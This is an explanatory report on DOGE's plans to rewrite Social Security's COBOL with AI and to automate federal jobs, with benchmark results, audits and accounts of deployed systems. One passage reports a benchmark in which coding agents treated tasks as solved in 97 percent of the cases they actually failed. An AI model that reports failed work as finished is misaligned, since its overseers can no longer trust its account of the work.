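# DOGE's plans to rewrite federal code with AI and automate federal jobs

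## What was proposed, according to leaks, letters and officials

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a US federal initiative that ran from January 2025 to July 2026. President Donald Trump created it by executive order on the first day of his second term, with the stated aim of modernising government technology and raising productivity. Two DOGE-linked proposals for using artificial intelligence (AI) in government became public in spring 2025. One was to replace, within months, a programming language from around 1960 used by the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays US retirement, disability and survivor benefits. The other came from Anthony Jancso, an early DOGE recruiter, who wrote that AI could take over work equal to 70,000 federal jobs.

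Both proposals became public piece by piece through journalists, a whistleblower and members of Congress, rather than through an official announcement. Their accounts disagree, especially about time and money.

### DOGE, its leaders and its end

Trump created DOGE from the US Digital Service, a technology unit in the Executive Office of the President. He renamed it the US DOGE Service and set up a temporary organisation inside it, due to expire on 4 July 2026. Agency heads also had to form DOGE teams of at least four people, typically a lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer.

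Accounts differed on who ran DOGE. The White House described the billionaire Elon Musk as a senior adviser to the president and named Amy Gleason acting administrator. Trump insisted that Musk was in charge, and a federal judge found that he was its de facto leader. Steve Davis, an early employee of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, ran the day-to-day work. Musk and Davis both left at the end of May 2025, but many of their staff stayed. In June, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told a House committee that one goal was to have DOGE "far more institutionalized" inside the agencies, Michigan Public (2025) reported. At SSA, key DOGE members took permanent jobs, some as the agency's top technology officials, according to ProPublica.

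The temporary organisation expired on schedule on 4 July 2026. Trump set no end date for the renamed Digital Service, and its current status is unclear.

### What Social Security's COBOL does

SSA's core software is written in COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language), which banks and governments still use to process transactions. COBOL programs issue Social Security numbers and manage payments, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration’s software* (2025). They work with a database called MADAM, which dates from the 1980s and is partly written in assembly language, a notation close to the processor's own instructions. Batch jobs do much of the routine work. These programs process large volumes of records in the background and gather the data SSA needs to calculate each payment.

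The language is fairly simple, but the business rules that SSA's programmers have written in it over the decades make the software difficult to migrate. A business rule is a legal or administrative rule in the form in which a program applies it, such as how to round a benefit. A migration moves a working system to another language or platform while keeping its function, so whoever migrates SSA's software has to preserve all of those rules. ProPublica reported that only a few programmers who understand the system's intricacies remain.

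Nearly every account puts the Social Security Administration's (SSA) COBOL code at more than 60 million lines, but that count is old. Futurism traced it to a 2014 SSA report. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden took it from 2016 testimony by the SSA's Office of the Inspector General, the agency's independent auditor and investigator, which also counted millions of lines in other languages.

The dispute was about how fast to replace this legacy system (old software or hardware that an organisation still depends on) and who should do it. Hardly anyone defended keeping it. The agency was also short of staff. In 2010 it had 67,000 workers for 60 million beneficiaries, and by 2025 it had 57,000 for 73 million, according to union figures in an article on Representative Larson's website.

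### A rewrite in months

WIRED broke the story on 28 March 2025, and other outlets summarised it the same day. SiliconANGLE reported that DOGE intended to rewrite SSA's COBOL in another language within months, with Davis leading the effort. According to Futurism, the plan covered the entire system. The new language would most likely be one such as Java, which often replaces COBOL in business systems of this age. At least ten DOGE staff were thought to be working at SSA by then, but the project's start date was unclear, and an internal SSA document listing the agency's priorities for May did not include it. A former senior SSA technologist warned that testing alone would take several years, which is the main reason a fast rewrite is risky.

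These write-ups look like several reports and are really one. They all rest on WIRED's unnamed sources.

At first, the use of generative AI was only inferred from the deadline. SiliconANGLE did not mention AI, and Futurism offered it as a guess ("it sounds like"). Rewriting 60 million lines in six months would mean about 330,000 lines a day, including weekends and without allowing time for testing, which no plausible team of programmers could do by hand.

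A firmer report came in April, when an unnamed person familiar with the project told Bloomberg, whose article Insurance Journal republished, that SSA would use AI to help upgrade its COBOL, at a cost of about $1 billion over three years. SSA did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. In the projects described elsewhere in the article, a programmer pastes a block of old code into an AI tool and asks what it does. The tool explains how the parts fit together, drafts missing documentation, and can translate the code into a language such as Java. Experienced engineers still oversee the work. Using AI this way is much more modest than handing the whole system to a model, and three years is a more ordinary schedule for it.

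### The Connolly letter and the rival timelines

On 17 April 2025 Representative Gerry Connolly, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Michelle Anderson, who was performing the duties of SSA's inspector general. Connolly was passing on what whistleblowers had told the committee's Democrats. MeriTalk reported three main allegations:

- Staff cuts, especially in the IT department, had left SSA slower to repair failed batch jobs, and an unrepaired failure can delay or stop payments.
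- A project called "SSA 2.0" would replace the COBOL systems "in a matter of weeks or months".
- DOGE was combining personal data from SSA, the tax authority and other agencies into one "master database".

Connolly asked Anderson to find out whether SSA had enough technical staff, had prepared adequately for leaving COBOL, and was protecting sensitive data. Connolly agreed that the government had to deal with its legacy systems, but wanted the work to come with planning, money from Congress and oversight. The White House did not answer a request for comment on the letter, according to GovExec's *DOGE is building a ‘master database’ of sensitive information* (2025).

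It is unclear whose plan the whistleblower meant. MeriTalk attributed it to DOGE in one sentence and to the Trump administration in another, while Bloomberg wrote that SSA planned it.

Connolly also cited SSA's earlier estimate of five years, the span of the modernisation plan the agency published in October 2017. The table's daily rate is 60 million lines divided by the number of calendar days, with "weeks or months" generously taken as six months.

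| Time | Cost | Lines per day | Origin | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Weeks or months" | Not given | 330,000 | Connolly's letter, in MeriTalk | Whistleblower |
| Three years | About $1 billion | 55,000 | Bloomberg, in Insurance Journal | One anonymous source |
| Five years | Not given | 33,000 | SSA's 2017 plan | Published agency document |

The published document is the best of the three sources, though it may not be the most accurate forecast. Its five-year timeline, starting in October 2017, would have ended in 2022, but the core systems still depended on COBOL in 2025.

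The whistleblower's figure and Bloomberg's appeared within weeks of each other and differ by a factor of at least six. Both could be accurate. DOGE's leaders may have wanted the work done in months while SSA's managers planned for it to take years, or the schedule may have grown longer after people who knew the system looked at it. No public evidence shows which explanation is right. The whistleblower's account somewhat supports WIRED's because it reached Congress separately, but the whistleblower may also have been one of WIRED's sources. Reports of a very short deadline therefore have one or two origins, all anonymous.

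### What Warren and Wyden asked

In a letter dated 10 June, Warren and Wyden raised the matter with Frank Bisignano, a former chief executive of the payments company Fiserv who had become SSA commissioner in May (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). They called the goal of upgrading SSA's systems "a worthy one" but objected to the haste and to DOGE attempting the work while the agency was losing the people who knew the systems best. They calculated that an error in only 0.1 percent of payments could interrupt the benefits of almost 70,000 people.

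The letter is weak evidence that the plan existed. For DOGE's intentions the senators cited WIRED's article and an MSNBC opinion piece by Waldo Jaquith, a former government technologist, and they wrote "reported" and "allegedly" where they described the plan. Its value lies in the eleven questions, which Bisignano could have answered from the agency's own records. The senators asked:

- whether SSA staff were working with DOGE on an upgrade, and whether they were following SSA's own modernisation plan, last updated in 2024, or one from DOGE;
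- whether anyone had substantially changed or deleted program code or database entries in 2025, and on whose orders;
- what share of the people on the project had training or experience in COBOL, and how long they had been in their jobs;
- how many technology staff SSA had fired or reassigned, or had otherwise lost;
- what protected personal data during the upgrade, and whether there had been unauthorised access, leaks or hacks.

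They wanted answers by 17 June. SSA does not appear to have published any.

Bisignano dealt with Congress on other subjects that summer. At a hearing on 25 June, he described a "technology agenda" for raising productivity, according to GovExec's *SSA head wants to beef up agency tech as it sheds thousands* (2025). In August he sent Warren a combative letter, but it answered a July request about telephone waiting times, GovExec (2025) reported. In July 2026, Wyden and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse told Bisignano that the replies to fourteen months of requests about DOGE had either failed to answer them or been disproved by the agency's own later admissions, according to Bracken's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (2026). Their complaint concerned DOGE's handling of data, not the COBOL.

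No written DOGE plan for the rewrite appears to have been published. The public documents are SSA's own 2017 plan and its 2024 update, which the senators feared DOGE would push aside. Bloomberg noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken publicly more than once about the need to overhaul government systems that run on COBOL, but those remarks did not confirm a deadline of months at SSA. Current and former SSA staff later told ProPublica that DOGE had not modernised the legacy software at all.

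### AI agents and the 70,000 jobs

The proposal to automate federal jobs developed over a longer period. In February 2025 an unnamed official told The Washington Post that the aim of DOGE's work was to replace people with machines. The official was interpreting other people's motives and gave no programme or number. Around the same time Thomas Shedd, who headed the technology arm of the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, told staff about an "AI-first strategy". Shedd's statement is better evidence because it came from a named official with authority over the work, but it was much vaguer about jobs.

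By March, GSA had given its employees a chatbot, GSAi, which ran on commercial models from Anthropic and Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that one employee rated it "about as good as an intern" and that staff were told not to enter non-public federal information into it. The agency had dismissed more than 1,000 people in February.

A chatbot of that kind answers questions but leaves the work to the user. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. For example, an agent might read a benefits form, look up the claimant's record, fill in the missing fields and send a reply, whereas a chatbot would only draft the reply.

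Jancso wanted to use AI agents in federal agencies. Jancso had worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, and had co-founded a start-up called AccelerateX. On 21 April 2025 Jancso posted a job advertisement for the project in a Slack group of about 2,000 former Palantir employees. WIRED saw the post and reported on it in May, in an article republished by Reader Supported News as *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents*. The new hires would design benchmarks (standard tests of the agents' performance) and deploy the agents in the agencies' live operations. Jancso claimed to have found more than 300 roles with "almost full-process standardization", which would free the equivalent of at least 70,000 full-time employees "for higher-impact work" within a year.

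A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the amount of work one full-time employee does. Agents that did a quarter of the work of 280,000 employees would free 70,000 FTEs without eliminating any jobs, and Jancso's wording allows for that. Some readers in the Slack group did not believe it, and one replied that DOGE did not seem interested in finding federal employees better work, according to Shalev, who writes the newsletter Narativ.

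Dividing 70,000 FTEs by 300 roles gives about 233 per role, so Jancso must have been thinking of common jobs that many people do in much the same way. The 70,000 FTEs are about 3 percent of the federal workforce, which the Washington Post put at 2.4 million, but more than the entire staff of SSA. They are also less than a quarter of the nearly 300,000 employees the administration forced out by other means in less than a year, by the Post's count.

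Nobody outside the project can check the 70,000 estimate. Jancso's post did not name the roles or explain how anyone had measured them, and a recruiter has an incentive to make a project sound large. WIRED's reporters saw the message, so its existence is well attested, but Jancso is the only source for the number. Shalev's account draws on WIRED's and adds no other source.

The project's connection to DOGE is also loose. Jancso called the project "DOGE orthogonal", and engineers use "orthogonal" to mean independent. Recruits would work on site in Washington without needing a security clearance, but it was unclear who would employ them. It is not known who in government, if anyone, commissioned the project, and no list of the 300 roles appears to have been published.

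## Can AI translate Social Security's code safely? Engineering analysis and tests

Many copies of a language model running at once could produce the 330,000 lines a day needed to rewrite SSA's COBOL in six months. It is harder to know whether the new code would pay the same people the same amounts, and how long SSA would need to check.

### The steps of a migration

A careful migration of a large system has about seven steps:

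1. List the programs and their connections. Two programs that never call each other may still use the same file, so a change to one can break the other. An AI tool can trace such links across a whole codebase.
2. Recover the business rules. Where the documentation is missing or out of date, engineers have to work out from the code what it does. AI tools can draft the explanation.
3. Translate the code. AI speeds up this step more than any other.
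4. Test the new programs. Engineers run them on chosen inputs and compare the results with those of the old programs. AI can write many of the tests, but someone who knows the benefit rules has to judge whether they cover enough cases.
5. Run both systems in parallel. In a parallel run the old and new systems process the same inputs, and engineers compare every output. AI can help sort the differences, but it cannot hurry the calendar. Social Security adjusts benefits for inflation once a year, so a three-month run could miss that code entirely unless engineers replay data from an earlier year.
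6. Switch over. Staff move the live data and the daily work to the new system, preferably one component at a time.
7. Keep a way back. The old system has to stay ready, with current records, in case the new one fails.

There is good evidence that AI helps with the early steps. Kalmantic had five models write documentation for 200 COBOL programs of 300 to 5,000 lines, and the models scored between 86 and 92 percent. General-purpose models did almost as well as those built for COBOL, and scores fell by at most 9 percent on the most complex programs. Insurance Journal reported an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that modernising a large financial institution's transaction system would have cost more than $100 million three years earlier, and "well less than half" of that with generative AI. McKinsey sells a tool for this work, so its estimate deserves some caution.

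### Copying the arithmetic

Suppose a program divides 10 by 3 and stores the result in a field with two decimal places. COBOL cuts off the extra digits unless the programmer has asked for rounding, so the field holds 3.33. Multiplying that by 3 gives 9.99, while a program that keeps full precision between the two steps gives 10.00.

If SSA's system has always produced 9.99, a migration that produces 10.00 changes somebody's benefit, even though most people would call 10.00 the better answer. Cutting off the digits may be an accident of the 1980s or may follow from a regulation. Either way, the new system has to do the same until someone with the authority to change the rule does so.

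Java can introduce a different error. Its usual type for fractions, floating point, stores numbers in binary, and 4.35 has no exact binary form. Multiplying 4.35 by 100 in Java therefore gives 434.99999999999994. If the program then drops the decimals to get whole cents, $4.35 becomes 434 cents.

Programmers can easily avoid the floating-point error by using BigDecimal, Java's exact decimal type. Exact decimals do not solve the 9.99 problem, though, because the translator still has to know where each COBOL field drops digits and do the same at every step.

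*IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) reports this problem in a tool that translates COBOL into Python by fixed rules and uses exact decimals throughout. The tool then turns both programs into formulas and uses a theorem prover to search for any input on which their results differ. If there is none, the tool certifies the programs as equivalent. In August 2026, Blain checked 49 certified programs, all written by other people, against a working COBOL compiler. In 24 of them, at least one variable had a different value, mainly because COBOL had cut numbers to fit their fields and the formulas had not. These were the simplest programs in the set. Blain has since changed the tool but has not repeated the check.

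Errors in conditions can cost far more than a cent. In an example that Blain wrote by hand, a tax program charges 24 percent on incomes up to and including $191,950 and 32 percent above that. The faulty translation has "less than" where the original has "less than or equal to", so it charges $61,424 instead of $46,068 on an income of exactly $191,950. Tests at $30,000, $75,000 and $150,000 would all pass, so a tester has to know the boundary values and test them.

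### The critique by We the Builders

We the Builders, a group of anonymous federal technologists, made a broader case against a fast rewrite. They argued that many of the rules are undocumented, so the work depends on long-serving staff who remember why an odd-looking line is there. They also argued that testing is most of the work, so faster translation saves less time than it seems to. The group also claimed that COBOL lacks automated testing and that AI translations are unusable without revision.

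The claim about automated testing is too strong. A free compiler, GnuCOBOL, lets COBOL programs run on ordinary computers, and researchers have built automated tests around it. One example is *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026), a benchmark published for Factory, a company that sells a coding agent. No public evidence shows whether SSA has good automated tests for its own programs.

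The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that errors in COBOL are harder to notice than errors in Java. When a Java program fails, it usually produces an error message that points to the fault. A COBOL program with a wrong field definition often compiles, runs and prints a plausible number. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which made the totals wrong too, yet 24 of the 29 tests still passed. Across the benchmark, agents treated the task as solved in 97 percent of the cases they failed. Tchourakov and colleagues add that feedback is even poorer on real mainframes (the large central computers that run much of this software), where programmers work through restricted terminals and submit jobs in batches.

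The US Air Force's experience with an earlier generation of models supports the group's view that AI translations are unusable as they come. An Air Force team used several models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, to turn COBOL and another legacy language, IDEAL, into a Java application. It also used AI to reconstruct lost technical documentation. In *Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate Advances Code Modernization with AI*, the team's chief technology officer, Stanley, called the project a breakthrough but said that the Java a model first produces "can often be incoherent". Stanley gave no program sizes or test results, so the trial provides little evidence about accuracy.

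### Tests of newer models

Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (19 October 2026) presents a test in which a model moves an existing COBOL application to another language without changing its behaviour. *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL* (Miranda, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 86.6 percent of migrations at low reasoning effort and 97.9 percent at a higher setting. OpenAI counted a migration as a success only if it passed every hidden test, with output that matched the original byte for byte. This is close to what a parallel run at SSA would check.

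Other tests used different material and gave lower scores. They include *Code Migration* (2026), from Vals AI, a company that ranks AI models, and *COBOL-Coder* (2026), a research paper on two small models trained specially for COBOL. Blain also tested a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, without the rule-based translator.

| Test | Material | How correctness was judged | Result on COBOL |
|---|---|---|---|
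| OpenAI, in Miranda | Applications moved to C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust | Every hidden test must pass, byte for byte | 97.9% of migrations |
| Vals AI | 10 collections of programs moved to Java | Share of hidden tests passed | About 70% |
| *COBOL-Coder* | Benchmark of COBOL-to-Java tasks | Code compiles; code passes tests | 97.9% compile; 83.9% pass |
| Tchourakov and colleagues | Repairs, new features and migrations | Hidden tests | 34.8% of tasks |
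| Blain | 94 programs moved to Python | Formal proof of equivalence | 43% proved |

Several of these results need qualifying. Tchourakov and colleagues tested models from early 2026, and their 34.8 percent covers all COBOL tasks; migrations from COBOL rarely worked. Blain's 43 percent is a lower bound, because the checker could not handle some translations that may have been correct. In *COBOL-Coder*, about one translation in seven from the better model compiled and then failed its tests, so compiling is weak evidence that a translation works.

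The gap between OpenAI and Vals AI is more puzzling because both tested GPT-6.1 Sol. Vals AI published an overall score of 65.12 percent for the model and 63.5 percent on the modern languages, which carry three-quarters of the weight, so the model's COBOL score must have been about 70 percent. Vals AI's score was lower even though it gave credit for each test passed, while OpenAI required the model to pass all of them.

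One explanation is that Vals AI chose harder programs. Its COBOL set includes batch jobs, terminal screens and data that persists between runs, all of which resemble the work at SSA. Another is that the tests were faulty. By the same calculation, nine of the ten top-ranked models scored between 68 and 70 percent on COBOL, although they differed widely on the other languages. Faulty tests may have capped their COBOL scores at about the same level. Vals AI has since replaced this version with one that has revised test suites.

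Even the best score would leave many faulty programs at SSA's scale. Miranda gives no sizes for OpenAI's programs. The median program in Blain's full collection had 18 lines, and the longest had 7,693. Suppose SSA's 60 million lines were 12,000 programs of 5,000 lines each, and a model migrated 97.9 percent of them correctly. About 250 programs would still be wrong, and nobody would know which ones until tests exposed them. The programs also pass data to each other, so a wrong value in one can cause a wrong payment several programs later. None of the tests in the table covers a connected system of that size.

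Formal proof could in principle replace much of the testing, but it is far from doing so. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025), an IBM paper, points out that no general method can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, and it judges existing tools too limited to connect COBOL with Java. Blain's results support this pessimism, since the checker could not fully model any of the 75 programs in two public sets of business applications. Running the code therefore remains the leading way to check a translation, although thorough testing takes a lot of effort and cannot prove the code correct. Asking another language model to review the Java is less reliable, partly because models often know too little about the IBM software that surrounds the COBOL.

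In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senators calculate that an error rate of 0.1 percent, or 99.9 percent accuracy, would still mean errors for almost 70,000 people every month. They chose that rate as an illustration rather than a forecast. It isn't directly comparable to a model's failure rate, which counts faulty programs rather than payment errors. A faulty program could affect every beneficiary if it calculates the monthly benefit, or nobody if it prints an unused report.

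### The dispute between Anthropic and IBM

Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, made the commercial case for AI-led migration on 23 February 2026. Its *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) argues that old systems stayed in place because understanding the code cost more than rewriting it, and that AI cuts that cost, so teams can finish "in quarters instead of years". The article names no completed COBOL migration that met such a schedule.

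Its recommended method is more cautious than the slogan. A team starts with one component with clear boundaries. AI suggests an order of work and drafts the tests, while the organisation's engineers choose what to move and decide whether the tests are good enough. Old and new code then run side by side, so a failure affects only a small part of the system. Replacing all of SSA's COBOL at once would go against this advice.

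IBM replied the same day with *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026), which argued that translating code and modernising a platform are different jobs. COBOL programs on an IBM mainframe depend on other software to store data, process transactions, control access and recover from failures, and translating the COBOL moves none of that software. Thomas wrote that most of the work is redesigning the data, replacing the environment the programs run in, and matching the old system's speed and reliability. He conceded that roughly 40 percent of COBOL runs on other kinds of computer, where the problem is different.

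Anthropic makes money when customers use its models to rewrite old code, and IBM makes money when they keep their mainframes. IBM also sells an AI tool for COBOL, and Thomas reported that one client had used it to cut the time for finding superfluous code from about eight hours to about 30 minutes. The two firms therefore agree that AI makes old code much quicker to understand, but disagree about how much of the job remains after that.

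IBM's argument has merit at SSA, whatever the company's motive. Even a perfect Java translation of the agency's COBOL would need the old MADAM database or a replacement for it, and converting the records is a separate project.

### Data and institutional knowledge

Better models have weakened two of the objections from 2025. AI no longer turns COBOL into unusable Java, at least for self-contained programs, and the shortage of people who can read COBOL matters less when a model can explain the code. The objections about data are almost as strong as before. Warren and Wyden warned that SSA holds wage histories that other agencies, such as the tax authority, could not adequately replace. States also use SSA's data to run food assistance and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. SSA can correct a miscalculated payment later if the underlying record is sound, but it may have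 nothing to correct it from if the migration damages that record.

New data also makes it harder to return to the old system. From the first day after a switchover, the new system records claims, deaths, changes of address and wage reports. If it fails three weeks later, the old database lacks three weeks of changes. Engineers therefore have to copy every change back into the old format for as long as they want to be able to switch back, and test that copying too.

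Institutional knowledge matters most during the parallel run. When the old system pays $9.99 and the new one pays $10.00, a model can find the line of code responsible and perhaps the relevant regulation. Someone at SSA still has to decide whether the old result is a legal requirement, a harmless quirk or a decades-old mistake. If it is a mistake, the agency must also decide what it owes the people it underpaid. A system with millions of lines of rules could raise thousands of such questions, and SSA was losing the staff best able to answer them.

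## What happened, according to audits and deployed systems

SSA did not replace its COBOL. *The Social Security Administration's Major Management and Performance Challenges* (2026), published in January by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, states that SSA had "no immediate plan to replace its legacy systems" and that, as of August 2025, four months after Connolly's letter, it had paused all system modernisation.

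### The plan for the code

The remark about the pause comes from a passage on a debt-management product that SSA had abandoned. It is good evidence that work had stopped by August 2025, but it doesn't show how long the pause lasted. Spending figures suggest it was temporary. *Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, part of the agency's April 2026 budget request, lists SSA's IT commitments, excluding salaries, as about $1.4 billion in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) and an expected $2 billion in fiscal 2026.

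SSA had struggled to plan a replacement long before DOGE arrived. *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024), an audit by Ernst & Young for the inspector general, found that SSA had no approved comprehensive strategy for modernising, replacing or retiring its legacy systems. The agency also lacked an adequate process for identifying and tracking those systems, which is the first step of a migration. For some of the sampled projects, SSA had not kept cost records or checked whether the spending had paid off. It agreed with all eight of the auditors' recommendations.

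Turnover made planning harder. SSA had had nine chief information officers since 2023, and it was losing skilled technical staff.

By April 2026, SSA was defending COBOL. In a passage of its budget request about moving to modern languages "where appropriate", it argued that COBOL had paid benefits reliably for decades. It also argued that a large move to another language would bring "enormous destabilization risks" and require running the old and new systems side by side for a long time. Critics had made much the same case against DOGE's plan in 2025. SSA now intends to keep COBOL where it works well, build new features with modern tools, and modernise the underlying databases and infrastructure. About two-thirds of the $1.9 billion IT budget for fiscal 2027 would maintain existing data centres, networks and phone systems, according to SSA's *FY 2027 President’s Budget*.

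The budget papers are strong evidence of SSA's current policy, but they do not show whether managers rejected the fast rewrite or DOGE lost interest in it.

In August 2026, SSA asked companies for ideas on an agency-wide AI strategy that would include AI agents, Edwards (2026) reported in *SSA Seeks Industry Input on Enterprise AI Strategy*. It wanted advice on choosing projects, recruiting specialists and designing the infrastructure. Responses were due by 28 September. Since SSA was still seeking advice on these matters, it was probably not about to hand 60 million lines of code to AI.

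### What DOGE did at Social Security instead

Some SSA officials welcomed DOGE because they thought the agency needed a technological overhaul. ProPublica's investigation, *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025), drew on 15 hours of interviews with Leland Dudek, who became the agency's acting head, and on dozens of other insiders. It reports that on 10 February 2025, Dudek and a colleague taped a 20-foot paper chart of SSA's systems to the wall of the office where the DOGE team would work.

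The DOGE team mostly looked for proof of the fraud that Musk and Trump had alleged and found none. It also pursued quick wins, many of which had little substance. Staff told Hager that DOGE could have reduced beneficiaries' paperwork or shortened the wait for disability claims and appeals, but did neither. Dudek helped DOGE at first and later tried to resist it, which gives him a motive to blame others. But the account also draws on a wider group of insiders, which makes it more credible, and it is consistent with the inspector general's finding that SSA had no replacement plan.

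### An AI tool for cancelling veterans' contracts

DOGE did use AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and VA had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, started work for DOGE there on 17 March. He finished the first version of a contract review tool the next day, using AI to help write it. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the contracts it had flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all called the code flawed.

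The tool used an older OpenAI model to process each contract twice. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel. Both times it received only the contract's first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which tend to contain little more than a summary. Its instructions were to spare "direct patient care" and flag work that VA staff could do themselves, but they included no information about how VA operates or which contracts the law requires.

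The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia could have taken the right values from a public database. The model flagged more than 500 contracts as easy to bring in-house, and it also flagged internet service for VA offices. ProPublica's analysis of the prompts found that the model recommended canceling a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients, even though it had marked every field "not found." The instructions corrected earlier mistakes only where the model had flagged too few contracts.

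By June 2025, VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. It is unclear whether the tool caused these cancellations. VA said its own experts reviewed each decision several times, and Lavingia said VA staff corrected the false values. VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all and would not tell Congress which ones.

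ProPublica's reporters had the tool's code, so they could show how it went wrong. They could not calculate its overall error rate, because that would require experts to check a random sample of all the contracts, including those the tool had not flagged. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, ProPublica reported.

### Who left the government

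Between January 2025 and January 2026, 386,826 people left the federal workforce. Only about 17,000 of them, or 4 percent, were formally laid off. The total includes people who would have retired or changed jobs anyway. It also does not subtract new hires, so the workforce shrank by less than that. Personnel records can show when and how someone left, but not who or what does that person's work now. Akram (2026) argues in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left* that the departures changed the expertise available to the government as well as the size of its workforce.

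SSA had 52,100 employees in September 2025, about 6,500 (11 percent) fewer than a year earlier. In March, its leaders had set a goal of reducing staff by 7,000, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The agency offered voluntary departures and early retirement without first showing that AI could do the work.

SSA's budget papers describe an AI tool that drafts the written reasons for disability decisions as a response to "claim backlogs and staff attrition". The remaining employees also took on more work, and SSA expected overtime to roughly double, from about 1,500 work years in fiscal 2025 to 3,100 in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the agency planned for slightly more full-time equivalents than in fiscal 2026, so its forecast does not show AI replacing large numbers of people.

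### What agencies have deployed

Most of the AI tools for government staff assist employees instead of doing their jobs. SSA's Policy Analysis Tool, a chatbot like GSA's GSAi, finds and summarises rules. Another SSA system, IMAGEN, summarises medical evidence for the people who decide disability claims.

A system called Straight Through Processing comes closer to replacing human work. It takes claims for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, from application to decision. SSA had processed more than 340,000 claims this way by 2026, GovCIO reported. That is about 5 percent of the 7.3 million retirement, survivor and Medicare claims that SSA completed in fiscal 2025. Such automation can run on fixed rules, so the number does not measure how much AI agents can do.

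The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, has gone further with agents. Its chief information officer said it had nearly 200 AI bots running autonomously in September 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). They resemble the agents that Jancso wanted, but the number of bots is a poor measure of how much work they do, since one might copy a few numbers between forms each day while another processes thousands of orders.

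SSA's national phone line is the largest of these systems by number of users. Automation handled 40 percent of its calls in fiscal 2026, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History* (2026), a summary of an SSA statement. The share was 37 percent in fiscal 2025, or 35 million of 94 million calls. That year, callers could use an automated menu for simple requests, such as checking a claim or replacing a Medicare card, and a chatbot answered 74 frequently asked questions, according to the inspector general's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025).

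The automated system may handle a call without solving the caller's problem. In fiscal 2025, 87 percent of callers who responded to an SSA survey said their first contact had resolved the issue, but the survey went only to callers who had spoken to an employee. Between May and September 2025, another 3.8 million people hung up on the automated system before completing anything.

### What the phone waits measure

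SSA's best-known result is that its average speed of answer fell from 28 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026. The agency often calls this figure the "average wait time", but it covers only the time callers spend on hold. When the expected wait is longer than five minutes, SSA offers to call back. It counts anyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

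In fiscal 2025, SSA employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold for an average of 59 minutes. Another 23.8 million callers received a callback after an average of 109 minutes. Counting each callback as a zero-minute wait gives an overall average of about 17 minutes, close to the 16 that SSA reported. Including the time people waited for callbacks raises the average to about 95 minutes. This somewhat overstates the burden, since people can do other things while they wait for a callback, but it is a better measure of how long it took to reach an employee.

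The inspector general's monthly figures show that service did improve during the year, whichever measure one prefers:

| Measure | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Time on hold for callers who did not take a callback | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Wait for a callback | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |
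| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

None of the waiting times include the roughly 25 million calls in fiscal 2025 that ended without service. Some callers gave up or heard a busy message. Others had accepted a callback that never came, because SSA cancels callbacks still outstanding at the end of the day.

The auditors recalculated SSA's metrics from its phone data and found them accurate. The Social Security Administration (2025) presented this as confirmation that service had clearly improved, while Warren, who had requested the audit, told Nextgov that Bisignano had lied about waiting times. The audit does support Warren on how misleading the measure can be. In July 2025 SSA had also removed callback times from its performance website. Bisignano told lawmakers that it changed the metrics to avoid discouraging people from calling.

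The audit became controversial in March 2026, when The Washington Post reported on an unpublished draft. The draft included a "total wait time" that averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours. Someone deleted that figure shortly before publication, according to The New Republic, which accused the administration of altering the report. The published version still gives hold and callback times separately, so readers can estimate the total.

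The 5.6-minute figure for fiscal 2026 comes from SSA, and the summary of its announcement does not include a callback time. The fiscal 2024 starting point is also uncertain, because SSA used a different phone system for most of that year and the auditors did not check that year's data.

Moving staff explains at least part of the improvement. The phone line's available staff fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 between October 2024 and June 2025. In July, SSA began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees to the line each day, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes in a month, even though the line served more callers. Those employees could not do their usual work on those days. SSA later moved about 2,000 people from processing claims to the phones, according to FedManager's *SSA Staffing Cuts Fuel Union Push for Additional $3 Billion*.

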